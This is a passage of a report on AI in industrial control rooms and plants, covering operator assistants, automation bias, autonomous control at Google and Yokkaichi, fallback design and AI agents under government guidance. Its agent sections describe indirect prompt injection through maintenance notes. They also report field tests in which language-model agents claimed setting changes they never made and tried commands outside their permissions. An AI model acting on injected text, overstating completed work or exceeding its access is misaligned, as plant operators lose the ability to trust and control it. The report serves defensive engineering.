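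Early warnings could also help operators. Honeywell (2025) reports that an AI assistant at a TotalEnergies refinery in Texas forecast five potential events an average of 12 minutes before an alarm. That is enough time to correct many problems. But Honeywell does not report how many forecasts were wrong or whether the assistant uses a language model.

Wrong suggestions also add to the operator's cognitive load, which the agencies list as a risk. In Alhazmi's experiment, the models intervened in 42 of the 60 runs in which the plant needed no help. All but one of these interventions were harmless in the simulation, but in a control room an operator would have had to read, assess and reject each one.

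Löwenmark and colleagues obtained better results with an agent that raises alarms about rotating machinery. In 20 tests on mostly healthy signals, it raised one false alarm and one redundant alarm. In another test, 75% of its alarms were meaningful, a rate the researchers consider much better than that of existing systems. They caution that direct comparisons are difficult and that longer operation on healthy machines would produce more false alarms.

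A summary can reduce reading but still cause harm if it omits an important alarm. Emerson's product keeps the original alarm list on the screen, which is safer, but the operator must either read both or trust the summary. Fu and Gabriel do not report measurements of how operators' response times changed, partly because the plants do not allow usage data to leave the site. A buyer could run a trial that records how long staff take to reach the correct diagnosis with and without the assistant, and how many messages they receive per hour.

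### Whether people notice wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two forms, in which people either act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. At the gas plant, an operator might accept a mistaken suggestion to restart, or miss a second fault because the assistant mentioned only the valve.

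Control rooms have received little study, and most of the available numbers come from other kinds of work. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a suitable experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group follows on-screen procedures, while the other also gets AI suggestions that include the root cause of a predicted failure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The AI's advice led 3.9% of one group and 9.0% of the other to switch to a wrong answer. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to flag, which may be the more common danger for someone watching a steady process.

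Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Many of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. In studies of experts doing their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Control-room operators are experts with a strong interest in getting the answer right, so the higher rates probably overstate their bias.

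The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably. In a control room, accepting a suggestion may take one click, while rejecting it may mean phoning a technician and waiting.

Mistakes add up even if operators rarely accept wrong suggestions. If an assistant makes 30 suggestions a day, 5% of them are wrong, and operators accept one in twenty of the wrong ones, they will act on bad advice about once every two weeks. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the assistant is allowed to suggest.

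### Reasons on the screen

CISA and its partners recommend that operators request clear documentation of how an AI system reached its output. They distinguish explainability, the reasons for one decision, from transparency, how the developers built the system and how it works as a whole. For the bleed valve, an explanation would include the rule and the readings behind the alarm. With transparency, the plant would also know which model it is using, how the supplier tested that model and which version of the control logic the model reads.

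The agencies concede that whether explainability and transparency tools are adequate for OT is "an open question". These tools are designed to help AI developers understand a system, but a control-room operator needs to know within a minute or two whether to trust one suggestion.

A written explanation may not help operators avoid following wrong advice, since a language model can write a fluent explanation for a wrong answer too. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, with advice from an AI model. Some also received an analysis written by a language model. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice, whether they saw it all at once or in sequence. These tasks are far from plant operation, but the finding is a reason not to treat fluent explanations as a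 safeguard.

Evidence that people can check is more useful than a written explanation. GE Vernova's assistant displays the retrieved control logic, which the language model cannot alter, next to the explanation so that an engineer can compare the two. According to Emerson's *Ovation Root Cause Agent* (2026), users can trace every conclusion to its source evidence. A buyer can test this by picking ten conclusions and looking up the evidence for each.

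Buyers should also test Emerson's claim that running the AI locally "ensures deterministic behavior" by asking it the same question ten times and comparing the answers. Running a language model locally does not remove the randomness that developers usually build into it.

### Procedures and training for checking advice

The agencies suggest putting recommendations from passive AI, which cannot act on its own, through the company's existing change management. This suits slow decisions. If the assistant identifies an alarm that sounds fifty times a day for no reason, an engineer can review the evidence, test a new limit and schedule the change. Emerson's product prepares such proposals for engineering review.

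Change management is too slow for a live alarm, because an operator with three minutes to respond can't wait for a committee to approve each action. The Joint Principles don't address this problem. One solution is to approve the responses in advance. Engineers would write and test a procedure for each important alarm, and the assistant could only direct the operator to one of these procedures. This would prevent the assistant from inventing steps, though it might still choose the wrong procedure.

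The agencies advise staff to check the assistant's suggestions against other sensors or their own senses. This check must be independent of the data the assistant used. If the assistant relied on the valve's position sensor, reading the same sensor on the SCADA display gives staff no new evidence. Compressor pressure, the sound of escaping air or a look at the valve itself would be better evidence.

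Staff also need to know what to do when an output is invalid. A short procedure could have them ignore the suggestion, follow the normal alarm procedure, warn colleagues on the shift and log the error. It should specify how many errors justify switching the assistant off. Otherwise operators will each decide for themselves when to stop trusting it, without the next shift knowing.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) identifies two main ways to reduce overreliance. Designers can make users consider the evidence for themselves, or show them how certain the model is. A control room could apply the first by asking the operator to enter a likely cause before the suggestion appears. This takes time, so it suits decisions such as a restart better than routine alarms. Neither method has a proven benefit for control-room operators. The experiment on correction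 effort supports the simpler measure of making a suggestion as easy to reject as to accept.

A company can measure its control-room operators' automation bias with the method used in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024). Participants assessed 20 tissue slides alone and then again with AI advice, and the researchers counted the correct assessments that became wrong after bad advice. A plant could do the same with 20 recorded alarms on a training simulator. A few of the suggestions would be deliberately wrong, and the two rounds would be far enough apart for people to forget their first answers.

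The company should judge the result by how many wrong suggestions staff accepted and how many right ones they rejected, not by the overall acceptance rate. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) points out that there is no agreed correct acceptance rate and that researchers usually define overreliance by whether the advice was right. If staff accept a wrong suggestion to restart even once in the simulator, the company has a good reason to stop the assistant from suggesting restarts.

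## AI that adjusts the process itself

The gas-plant assistant has no effect until a person acts on its suggestion. Active AI sends its output straight to the equipment, so a wrong output can move a valve before anyone reviews it. Drayton Valley's dosing agent works this way. Two older systems, in Google's data centres and at a Japanese chemical plant, are more useful for studying oversight because their developers described the limits, the off switch and the fallback.

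### Google's cooling control in 2018

From 2016, an AI system built by Google and its sister company DeepMind recommended settings for fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment, and data-centre staff decided whether to use them. *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2018) reports that this cut cooling energy by around 40%. But staff complained that the recommendations took too much effort to carry out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the successor, which changed the settings itself.

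Every five minutes, the AI in Google's cloud took a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions with low confidence scores and chose the combination that was predicted to use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. It sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against a second set of constraints before carrying them out. The second check could stop a bad command even if a software fault had disabled the first.

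Staff could switch from AI control to on-site rules at any time. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system switched automatically to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao don't define.

Google reported that cooling was 12% more efficient than before at the start of autonomous control and about 30% more efficient after nine months. This is Google's own before-and-after comparison, and other changes at the sites may account for part of the gain. The figure for the earlier advisory system was higher, although the two may not use the same measure. Gamble and Gao say they deliberately kept the autonomous system within a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety, which could explain a lower figure.

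### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The chemical plant at Yokkaichi, which JSR owned until ENEOS Materials took over in April 2022, makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. A distillation column separates the butadiene from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid level in the column must stay steady even as the weather and the supply of waste heat change.

Conventional controllers ran most of the process. The most common type, a PID controller, adjusts a valve based on the gap between a reading and its target, how that gap has built up over time and how fast it is changing. Neither PID nor more advanced model-based control could manage this column well. Staff therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

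Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, trained a reinforcement learning model to set those two valves. The model learned on a simulator in about 30 trials, as Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* explains. Yokogawa (2022) reports that engineers next compared the model with past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. They then gave it live readings and asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

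The AI took direct control on 17 January 2022 and ran the column for 35 days, until a planned maintenance shutdown. The companies had set a target of 30 days.

| | Google's cooling, 2018 | Yokkaichi column, from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI could change | Settings of fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment | The positions of two valves |
| How often | Every five minutes | No interval given; staff had adjusted the valves about every 15 minutes |
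| Limits | Constraints in the cloud and again on site | Rule-based limits, plus the plant's existing alarms and interlocks, which block an action unless set conditions hold |
| Who could stop it | Data-centre operators | Control-room operators |
| Fallback | On-site rules | The normal control system, presumably with staff setting the two valves by hand |
| Reported result | Efficiency gain of 12%, rising to about 30% | 35 days with no product outside its specification; about 40% less steam than manual control over the first year |

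Yokogawa (2023) measures the 40% reduction against the steam that staff had previously used to maintain the liquid level, not against the whole plant's steam use.

The 35 days are also limited evidence of reliability. By the formula used for the water utility's tests, they aren't enough to rule out a failure about every 12 days with 95% confidence. The later record is much stronger. Yoshiro Sakura, an ENEOS manager, reported in 2026 that the AI had run for more than four years without model-related problems, which by the same formula would rule out failures more frequent than about one every 16 months. He was speaking at a Yokogawa conference, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage.

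The same model may not have run unchanged throughout. Yokogawa announced in 2023 that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the trial. A company that cites the record in its own safety case should check which version it applies to.

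Staff at Yokkaichi said that operators phoned one of them several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Nobody stopped it, and it turned out to be right. But an operator who asks permission first loses minutes, so the written procedure should let anyone on shift switch the AI off without a call. A strange-looking move is also a poor test of whether the AI has failed, since good moves surprised the operators both here and at Google.

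### Wider use by 2025 and 2026

On 29 October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several cooperating AI agents were controlling part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. The agents run the unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports preliminary reductions of 10–15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use.

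The precautions resemble those at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and left the plant's safety functions in place. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the system was still undergoing detailed evaluation. Using several agents adds a new difficulty because one agent's action changes the conditions for the others, so testing each agent alone would not be enough.

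Yokogawa claims only that such AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". In Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan estimated that deployment usually follows a year or two of work. He said customers had grown comfortable with AI that advises and were now moving to AI that controls, though he expected people to keep validating some of its actions.

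Suppliers now aim to have AI control more than two valves. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) announced a product for the petrochemical company Borouge International, but the headline is a supplier's promise rather than a measured result.

Some companies still keep a person between the AI and the process. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* describes models that recommend settings within seconds at plants in Marl and Antwerp. Operators review the recommendations before changing anything. After one site introduced a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024, daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6%. Evonik is developing automatic transfer of the results to its control systems, but it is already saving energy without that step. A company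 should compare the further gain from automatic control with the cost of the extra protection that such control requires.

### What the agencies ask of active AI

CISA and its partners tell companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, citing safety and latency (delay). AI may be too slow for some processes, especially if data have to travel to a cloud service and back. Adding a person doesn't solve that problem, because people are usually even slower. For fast processes, the guidance is best read as leaving control to conventional equipment.

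The agencies also warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend intervention points based on safety thresholds, other sensors or state changes. They give no examples, but the three might work as follows on a distillation column.

- **Safety threshold:** the level moves too far from its target, so the AI loses control of the valves until an operator restores it.
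- **Other sensor:** a second level sensor disagrees with the first, so the AI may not move the valves until an operator has found out which is wrong.
- **State change:** the column is about to start up, shut down or receive a different feedstock, so the AI needs an operator's approval to continue.

Read strictly, this advice covers only AI that rewrites the control program. The Google and Yokogawa systems sent settings to the control program without rewriting it. But a wrong valve position can do as much damage as a wrong line of code, so companies should apply the advice to both kinds of AI.

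### How much time a person has

An intervention point is useful only if a person can act in time. In an invented example, an AI system opens the inlet of a tank too far. The tank has 10 cubic metres of spare volume, and liquid enters 2 cubic metres a minute faster than it leaves, so the tank will overflow in 10 / 2 = 5 minutes.

The control-room operator needs two minutes to notice the alarm, four to find the cause and two to close the inlet. By the end of those 8 minutes, 16 cubic metres of excess liquid have entered and 6 have spilled, so the plant cannot rely on the operator, however conscientious, to prevent an overflow.

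An automatic trip can stop the tank from overflowing. It acts when 3 cubic metres of spare volume remain, which happens after 3.5 minutes, and closes the inlet in 30 seconds. At most 1 more cubic metre enters in that time, so at least 2 cubic metres remain empty.

| Protection | Spare volume when the response begins | Response time | Largest excess inflow it can handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 10 cubic metres | 8 minutes | 1.25 cubic metres a minute |
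| Automatic trip | 3 cubic metres | 30 seconds | 6 cubic metres a minute |

The last column is the spare volume divided by the response time. If the inlet could admit more than 6 cubic metres of excess liquid a minute, engineers would have to set the trip lower or fit a faster valve.

The AI might not correct its own mistake in time either. If it took a snapshot every five minutes, as Google's does, a bad command sent just after one snapshot would fill the tank by the next.

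Earlier warnings can give people more time. Honeywell's refinery assistant gave an average of 12 minutes' notice, which would be plenty for the operator in the example. But that average comes from only five events, and some of those warnings may have given much less notice. A forecast also needs a developing trend, which a sudden bad command may not produce.

Other alarms can use up the time an operator has to respond. EEMUA 191, a guideline from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, recommends that operators receive no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* describes a Romanian refinery that had over 2 million alarms a month, or about 46 a minute across the site. At that rate, an operator would have been unlikely to respond to any particular alarm within eight minutes.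 Engineers using Emerson's alarm-management software cut the total to under 50,000 a month, a little over one a minute. If a dozen operators shared these, each would receive roughly one every ten minutes.

Asking operators to approve every command would add to this load. An AI system that acts every five minutes would need 288 approvals a day, twice the rate EEMUA recommends for alarms. Operators would probably start approving commands without checking them.

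Human approval works well for decisions that can wait an hour or a week, such as whether to install a new model, widen its limits or restart it after a trip. It can't protect a process that goes wrong faster than people can respond. It also fails if a tank's only level sensor sticks, because the operator sees the same false reading as the AI.

### Operating bounds and thresholds

The agencies advise companies to establish safe operating bounds for their devices and set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. They don't suggest specific values because every process is different. The hypothetical tank might have four limits.

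| Limit | Invented setting | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Command | The AI may open the inlet valve between 20% and 60%, by at most 5 percentage points at a time | The control system rejects any other command |
| Performance | The level stays more than 5% from its target for 15 minutes | Conventional control takes over |
| Early safety limit | 10 cubic metres of spare volume remain | Conventional control takes over immediately and an alarm sounds |
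| Trip | 3 cubic metres of spare volume remain | The safety instrumented system closes the inlet |

The command limit blocks a single large change but not an error that builds up in small steps. Eight permitted steps would take the valve from 20% to 60%, and each would look harmless. The performance limit catches this error because it is checked against the tank's actual condition, whatever the AI requested.

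With a tighter performance limit, the system detects trouble sooner but hands control back more often for harmless disturbances. Yokkaichi's model keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff there would like to keep it within about 2%. If a company set its handover limit at 2% before the AI could achieve that, the process would be in fallback much of the time.

CISA and its partners add that software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection" as a company's processes mature. An anomaly detector can flag a suspicious pattern while every reading is still within its limits. But it may flag an unusual but successful adjustment as a fault, and engineers can't test it as thoroughly as a fixed limit. Adding anomaly detection to the fixed limits is safer than replacing them.

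Engineers already have methods for finding the failures that limits have to cover. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process using prompts such as "no flow" and "more flow" to work out the causes and consequences of each. For AI, the team could add prompts such as "no command", "late command" and "command based on an old reading". *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability*, from Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, explains how assessing AI relates to HAZOP and similar methods. One manager from each of the two companies in the Yokkaichi trial had served on the committee that wrote guidelines on this subject for Japan's industry ministry.

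The December 2025 Joint Principles take the same approach, telling companies to add AI failure states to their existing functional safety and incident response processes. Those processes should cover how to bypass or replace the AI system.

### Handing control back

The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully" and revert to traditional automation or manual operation. They don't describe the steps. A sound sequence for the tank would be:

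1. **Detect the fault.** The conventional control system checks each command and reading against the limits. It also expects a regular signal from the AI, so that a crashed computer doesn't go unnoticed. These checks have to run outside the AI system, since a faulty AI system may not report its own fault.
2. **Reject the command or freeze the valve.** The control system ignores the bad command and holds the last accepted position. It may hold it only briefly, because the process doesn't stop. In the overflow example, the last accepted position is the problem, and freezing the valve there would flood the tank in five minutes.
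3. **Hand over without a jump.** A conventional controller takes charge, starting from the valve's actual position.
4. **Alert staff.** One clear alarm tells operators that the AI is off, why, and what now controls the valve. The AI stays off until a person has found the cause and restarts it. Otherwise control could switch back and forth every few minutes.

The third step needs preparation. Suppose the AI holds the valve at 50% while the idle PID controller, which has been adding up an error it could not correct, calculates 30%. A simple switch would move the valve by 20 percentage points at once and might upset equipment downstream. Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, in which the idle controller tracks the real valve position and adjusts its stored error to match. When it takes over, its first output is 50%, and it moves the valve from there. Gamble and Gao list a similar smooth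 transfer among Google's safeguards.

The conventional controller must respond quickly even if it starts smoothly. If it takes over with 10 cubic metres of spare volume, it has 3.5 minutes to reduce the inflow before the trip acts. Engineers should test whether it can do that from the worst valve position the AI is allowed to choose.

The safety instrumented system stays independent throughout. It has its own sensor and preferably its own shut-off valve, and neither the AI nor the conventional controller can change its limit, so it still closes the inlet if every earlier step fails. Yokkaichi follows the same principle. Sakura said the AI model "was never the only safety barrier".

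A fallback also has to be able to control the process. Google's on-site rules were a complete automation system of the kind data centres already used. At Yokkaichi, conventional automation had never controlled the two valves satisfactorily, so if the AI is switched off, staff would probably have to make about 96 manual adjustments a day, which they may not have done regularly for years. That is safe as long as they remember how and have time.

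### A command path into the plant

An AI system that controls a valve has to send commands into the plant. The agencies prefer push-based designs, in which data only go out, but they don't ban other designs and they also accept brokered ones. They don't explain how an active system's commands should get back into the plant.

Google's cloud sent commands to the data centres and stayed in constant communication with them, a connection the agencies would rather avoid. The on-site check reduced the danger, but only from harmful commands that someone had thought to write a constraint against.

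Yokogawa's later design separates training from control. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the customer supplies two years of process history and Yokogawa generates the model from it. The model runs on a computer at the plant, between levels 2 and 3 of the automation hierarchy, and communicates with the control system through OPC, a common standard for exchanging industrial data. Gopalakrishnan told Chemical Processing that he would not be comfortable opening his control system to a cloud application.

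This design resolves most of the conflict. The training data can leave through a push-based link, and the only permanent command path is short and stays inside the plant. Engineers still have to bring each new version of the model into the plant, so they should test it before they install it.

The short path needs restrictions too. The control system at a plant like Yokkaichi could accept only the two valve positions from the AI computer, and only within the command limits. An attacker who took over that computer could still waste steam and spoil some butadiene, but could not disable an alarm or reach the safety instrumented system. A company that also follows NCSC's rule against direct control by analytics systems has to openly classify an active AI system as a controller and protect it like one.

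### AI that maintains a "known safe state"

CISA and its partners list "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small pre-trained models in PLCs at level 1. Keeping a process safe seems to involve critical decisions, yet in their table of risks they doubt that AI is reliable enough to make such decisions independently.

The wording allows a milder interpretation. The table describes these as predictive models "for classification", so the model might only label the process as normal or abnormal, while ordinary logic in the PLC decides what to do. The agencies' strongest sentence, which opposes using AI for safety decisions, also names language models, which are very different from a small model in a PLC. But their doubt about letting AI make critical decisions independently applies to AI in general, and if the PLC always acts on the model's label, the model is in effect making the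 decision.

The two statements would be compatible under a rule that lets the model request the safe state but never cancel or delay a trip. If the model detected an abnormal filling pattern in the invented tank, it could send the PLC a request to close the inlet with 6 cubic metres of spare volume left. If the model missed the problem, the independent trip would still act at 3 cubic metres.

The rule protects against missed faults but not false alarms. A model that wrongly closes the inlet stops production, and if the tank supplies a town, repeated closures could leave people without water. Some processes cannot be safely switched off. Shutting down a data centre's cooling, for example, can overheat the servers. Before a model may request a safe state, engineers therefore have to establish what that state is, how long the plant can remain in it and what harm a false request would cause.

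## AI agents with access to plant systems

An AI agent built on a language model can diagnose a fault, as the gas-plant assistant does, and then act on the diagnosis. It chooses its own steps and uses the result of each one in the next, often before anyone has looked at that result. Suppose the company with six pumping stations and one engineer buys such an agent for maintenance. The agent reads work orders, queries plant records, books repair crews and can change some settings in the PLCs.

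### One work order, step by step

A contractor reports that a pump at station 4 is vibrating. The agent plans a repair and decides to fill the tank higher than usual beforehand, so the town has water while the pump is off.

| Step | Permission it needs | What a mistake could do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the work order | Read work orders | A wrong station number sends every later step to a healthy pump |
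| 2. Check the pump's power and flow | Read the copy of the plant archive outside the OT network | The agent diagnoses the wrong fault |
| 3. Order a bearing | Place orders up to a set price | The company wastes money, or the crew fits the wrong part |
| 4. Book a crew to switch the pump off and repair it | Write to the maintenance calendar | The crew switches off the station's only working pump |
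| 5. Raise the level at which the pump stops | Write one limit in one PLC | The tank overflows |
| 6. Restore the limit and close the work order | Write the same limit and update the work order | The wrong limit stays in force while the records show a finished job |

The PLC normally stops the pump at four metres. If the agent raises that limit to 5 metres and the tank overflows at 4.5, the level never reaches the limit and the PLC does not stop the pump. The pressure switch does not help, because an overflowing tank does not raise the pressure in the pipe. Engineers can prevent the overflow by setting a maximum in the PLC, say 4.3 metres, that the agent cannot change.

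An AI agent that can book a crew can cut off a town's water without access to a controller. The crew trusts the calendar, drives to the station and switches off the pump by hand. Keeping the agent out of the OT network blocks its commands, but staff can still act on the paperwork it produces.

Small error rates also add up over several steps. If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time, and errors are independent, the whole job succeeds only about 74% of the time. Checking only the last step would miss many of the failures, since an agent that has picked the wrong pump may still schedule its repair correctly.

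### Instructions hidden in plant records

An attacker can also cause such errors deliberately through prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the indirect form, in which instructions in outside content influence an agent even though their source has no authority to direct it. The attacker never talks to the agent, which finds the text while doing a legitimate job for someone else.

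A PLC program handles commands and data separately, so a tank reading cannot become a new rule. A language model receives the engineer's request, its standing rules and the contractor's notes all as text, and nothing guarantees that it will use the notes only as information. If the notes contain a sentence worded as an order, the model may follow it. Filters and training reduce this risk but do not remove it.

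The danger depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Suppose a contractor may write notes but may not change tank limits. If the agent follows an instruction in those notes to change a limit, it uses its own permission to make the change. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy". The log then shows an approved agent making a routine change, so staff may take longer to notice the attack.

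*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents against this kind of attack in computer-network operations. The malicious text is placed in tickets, logs and change notes, which are similar to a maintenance department's records. When a scenario includes an approved change, applying it counts as useful only if the tool, device, patch, approval state, maintenance window and request number all match trusted records.

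The pumping company could enforce a similar match. Before a new limit reaches the PLC, conventional software would check that the engineer had approved that value for that station and day. If the agent has no write access to the approval records, it could not create an approval even if the notes misled it. The company would need the same check for calendar entries that take a pump out of service.

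### Agents in the December 2025 guidance

CISA and its partners include AI agents in the scope of the December 2025 guidance, but otherwise mention them only in the definitions and at the business levels of the table of AI uses. Their only advice specific to agents is the short remark about error-checking.

Some of the general advice in the Joint Principles matters more for agents than for other AI. If the maintenance agent used the engineer's login, investigators could not tell which of them had raised the tank limit. Logging the agent under a separate identity, as the agencies want, would show which one did it but wouldn't stop the agent from making the change. The advice to limit active control without a human in the loop would cover changes to the tank limit, but probably not to the calendar.

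The guidance barely covers chains of actions. The closest passage is a phrase in the risk table about cascading failure "due to tighter coupling of actions". The agencies do not discuss which permissions each step should have, how an early error spreads, or what happens when one agent delegates work to another. Checking each output separately would not catch the wrong station number, because the bearing, the appointment and the new limit could all be valid for the wrong station.

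### The May 2026 guidance on agents

Six agencies released *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). They were ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre, CISA, NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The FBI and the German and Dutch agencies did not take part this time. The May guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models and sorts their risks into five categories. The examples below apply these categories to the pumping company.

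- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than its task requires. The maintenance agent needs to change a limit at one station but can change it at all six.
- **Design and configuration:** the set-up is insecure. The system checks the agent's permission only at start-up, so the agent can still change limits after the engineer has withdrawn her approval.
- **Behaviour:** an agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it. Told to reduce the number of overdue jobs, the agent closes work orders without arranging repairs.
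- **Structure:** a fault spreads through connected agents and tools. A diagnostic agent names the wrong pump, and the purchasing and scheduling agents accept it.
- **Accountability:** nobody can trace what caused an action. Each agent's log shows a step that looks correct, and none explains why the tank ran dry.

ASD and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task could simply be reduced or dropped. Under a strict reading, the maintenance agent could search old work orders and draft new ones, but not change a tank limit.

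The agencies don't define "low-risk", but they ask organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. The engineer can use these criteria to sort the six steps. Ordering a bearing, for example, is more reversible than overfilling a tank, because she can usually cancel the order but can't put the spilled water back.

The agencies say that the people who design or run the system decide which actions need human approval, and that the agent takes no part in that decision. An agent must not carry out a high-impact action until a person has approved it. The engineer could require her approval for every change to a limit, and the agent could not then skip approval for a ten-centimetre change because it was small.

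Both documents treat AI security as part of an organisation's existing security programme and call for testing, monitoring and human oversight. They differ mostly in how much they require.

| Subject | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Those for which AI is the most appropriate solution, but almost certainly no safety decisions by language models | Low-risk and non-sensitive tasks only |
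| Identity | Distinct from people and machines in the logs | Each agent also has its own cryptographic keys, and the organisation blocks agents missing from its register |
| Access | Access controls, and preferably no standing access into the OT network | The minimum for each task, checked at every request; agents cannot change their own permissions |
| Human approval | Limited active control without a human in the loop | Prior approval of high-impact actions |
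| Chains of actions | A brief warning about tightly coupled actions | Separate agents for separate functions, limits on planning and delegation, and shared audit logs |
| Physical processes | Functional safety, and fallback to conventional or manual operation | No detailed advice |

The May guidance is stricter about agents but contains little about plants. It is intended partly for operators of critical infrastructure, but its stated subject is agents in IT environments. For OT governance, the agencies refer readers to the December guidance, and they list *Secure by Demand*, the guide to buying OT products, among further resources. A company that wants to use an agent in a plant has to combine the May and December guidance itself.

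Some of the IT advice needs changes to suit a pumping station. The agencies want agents to stop and ask a person when a situation is uncertain. If a maintenance agent raises a tank's limit and then stops to ask, the raised limit stays in place until someone answers. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, but expiry doesn't undo changes already made with them. The PLC should therefore restore the normal limit by itself after a fixed time.

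The agencies propose approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, with a human added when the stakes are high. Agents can share an error, which weakens this check. Two agents that read the same wrong station number, for example, may both approve a repair based on it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from engineering: two simulation reports that rely on one faulty model of a part do not count as independent evidence. In Vyas and Mercangöz's test of a small model, fixed rules also screened actions better than a second language model did, so approval by agents should be added to fixed limits rather than replace them.

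### Agents tested on equipment and records

The most direct field evidence comes from South Korea, where Joo and Kim (*Narrow and Deep*, 2026) let language-model agents change settings on a real air-handling plant. The plant, which several research groups use daily, supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The agents had to raise the dew point, a measure of moisture, into a target range in eight runs and raise the temperature in six. They succeeded in 12 of the 14 runs.

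Every command went through a safety layer, ordinary software that checked which setting the command would change, whether the value was within range, whether a person had recently intervened, and how large and frequent the changes were. It blocked 25 of 61 commands, 15 because they named a setting that was not allowed in that run, nine because they exceeded the limit on total change, and one because the step was too large.

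Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change or by how much, so the refusals aren't evidence of disobedience. They show what would have reached the controller without the safety layer. In 11 cases, correct knowledge of the plant led the agent to attempt a change outside its permissions. It tried to change the chilled-water setting, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the permitted one.

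The agents' false reports are more worrying. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported changes they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes while reporting five changes, and it gave readings that supposedly confirmed four of them. When it saw that the setting had not moved, it blamed the plant. If the maintenance agent reports that it has restored the tank limit to four metres, the engineer should check the value in the PLC. Joo and Kim likewise want the safety layer's log, not the agent's account, to be the record of what happened.

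They also found that agents may not use the records they can access. In 80 trials, agents diagnosing past incidents could search the plant's operating journal, but they did so in only four. Their answers improved when the researchers put the journal's lessons directly into the prompt. A company with years of useful work orders shouldn't assume that its agent will look for the relevant one.

*AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 141 maintenance tasks in a simulated environment, using 4,200 work orders and data from four chillers and two air-handling units. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks. When a planner had to lay out all the steps in advance, GPT-4.1 completed 38% and no model exceeded 46%. Two smaller models did well on sensor questions but completed only 2 and 7 of the 36 work-order tasks.

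Two of the benchmark's findings matter for safety, although it does not measure physical harm. Among 881 recorded runs, the researchers found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had completed, so false reports are not limited to the Korean plant. Letting specialised agents ask the coordinating agent for clarification raised one model's completion rate from 59% to 66%, and an agent that can ask which station a work order means is less likely to guess.

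These scores are old for 2026, and current models may well do better. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026) describes an enlarged benchmark of 467 scenarios but still lists GPT-4.1, at about 65%, as the best on the leaderboard. The failures clustered in tasks that required counting across documents, combining several sources or following unstated relationships between pieces of equipment, such as two pumps feeding the same tank.

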